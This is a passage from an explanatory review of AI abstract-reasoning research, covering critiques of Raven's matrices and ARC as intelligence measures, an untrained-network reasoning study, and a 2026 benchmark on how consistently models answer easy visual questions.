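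They support this with research on human intelligence. One widely accepted theory divides fluid reasoning into deductive, quantitative and inductive parts, and puzzles made of figures mostly test the inductive part. Some psychologists therefore advise against using Raven's test alone to estimate general intelligence. Even less evidence supports using ARC this way. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had no evidence that ARC scores correlate with fluid intelligence in people, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou know of none since.

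Raven's test is informative about people because those who do well on it tend to do well on other mental tasks too. A network trained only on matrix puzzles can't do any of those other tasks, however high its score, so its score doesn't indicate broader ability as a person's does.

The distinction between the two kinds of abstraction is less clear-cut than the examples suggest. XOR is a logical relation whether it applies to sentences or to lines in a picture, and many of the strongest ARC systems write programs, which Arkoudas and Batzoglou themselves describe as bringing language back in. They also have a stake in the argument because they promote a rival test, a set of tasks about logical proofs. But their conclusion that figures alone can't measure reasoning as a whole seems right, so neither WReN's failures nor a perfect ARC score shows how well a system can follow an argument or explain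 a cause.

### Learning a rule from the puzzle itself

GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 refutes one version of the sceptical argument, that neural networks can't learn a new visual rule from a few demonstrations. The score doesn't test another version, that they can't do so with as little total experience as a person, because the model's pretraining counts as experience under Chollet's definition. Nobody can say how much of that experience is relevant to ARC, so the model's efficiency in Chollet's sense is unknown.

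At the opposite extreme, Barak and Loewenstein (2024) tested a network with no prior training in *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*. Each problem shows a sequence of five images and four options for the sixth. One property (the number of objects, their size or their shade) increases from image to image, while the others stay constant or vary at random.

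For every problem, they started with new random weights. An encoder turns each image x into a single number Z(x), and the network takes ten small training steps to reduce the average of

(Z(xᵢ) − Z(xᵢ₊₁) + θ)²

over the four pairs of neighbouring images, where θ is an adjustable constant. The loss is zero if Z rises by θ each time. For instance, if the five images get the values 1 to 5 and θ is 1, an option with the value 6 fits perfectly, while an option with the value 3 scores (5 − 3 + 1)² = 9. The network chooses the option with the lowest score.

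The model was right 58% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. On problems with no random variation, it was sometimes almost perfect. It can't have relied on memory of other problems, because it had never processed any.

Barak and Loewenstein also worked out why this succeeds. Even with random weights, the encoder's first layers contain some units whose activity rises or falls along the sequence. Training changes the connections from those units most, so the encoder learns to amplify whatever changes steadily. Keeping the first layers at their random values made no significant difference to accuracy (57%), but keeping the later layers fixed lowered it to 34%.

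The same mechanism limits the method. When a property alternated between two values, accuracy was 24%, no better than guessing. The network starts with a strong bias towards steady change, which takes the place of training examples. Barak and Loewenstein also acknowledge that the network can't break a problem into parts, as people do with the rows and columns of a matrix.

After the network practised on 1,000 easy problems about number, without feedback on its answers, its accuracy on number problems rose from 50% to 84%. But practice on one property lowered accuracy on the others. The study shows that a network can find some relations without training on similar puzzles, which is a counterexample to the view that networks only retrieve what they have memorised. It does not show a general ability, because the method finds only one kind of pattern and practice made the network more specialised.

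### How consistent are the newest models?

A model that can solve a kind of problem may not solve it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

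The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get a whole family of questions right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers without a miss. On this measure, the five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, its 97.8% accuracy on single tries would give it about a 70% chance (0.978¹⁶) of getting a question right on all 16 tries. It does much better than that because it tends to get the same few questions wrong each time.

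The pattern within families is more relevant to transfer. In most families where one of the 12 best models made any error, it got only one question wrong and answered the other three correctly every time. This suggests that the models have the ability being tested, but that details of a particular question can still make them fail. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

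The 86% is not evidence of a shortfall compared with people. Human participants answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and only 63% of the questions were answered correctly by all four people who tried them. Participants did not answer the variants or repeat any question, so their consistency is unknown. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes the set harder for models than a random sample of easy questions.

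About 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. A language model classified the errors, and a second model's classification gave 72%. More reasoning helped little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its consistency fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in current models on its 2,876 visual questions, which people find easy.

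*Humanity's First Exam* contains almost no abstract puzzles. None of its analogy questions survived the quality checks, and only four families involve finding a rule from examples. It is only indirectly relevant to matrices and ARC, but it has a practical consequence for testing current models on them. If a model fails a puzzle presented as a picture, the tester should first ask it to describe the picture, because the model may have misread the panels and then reasoned correctly from that misreading.
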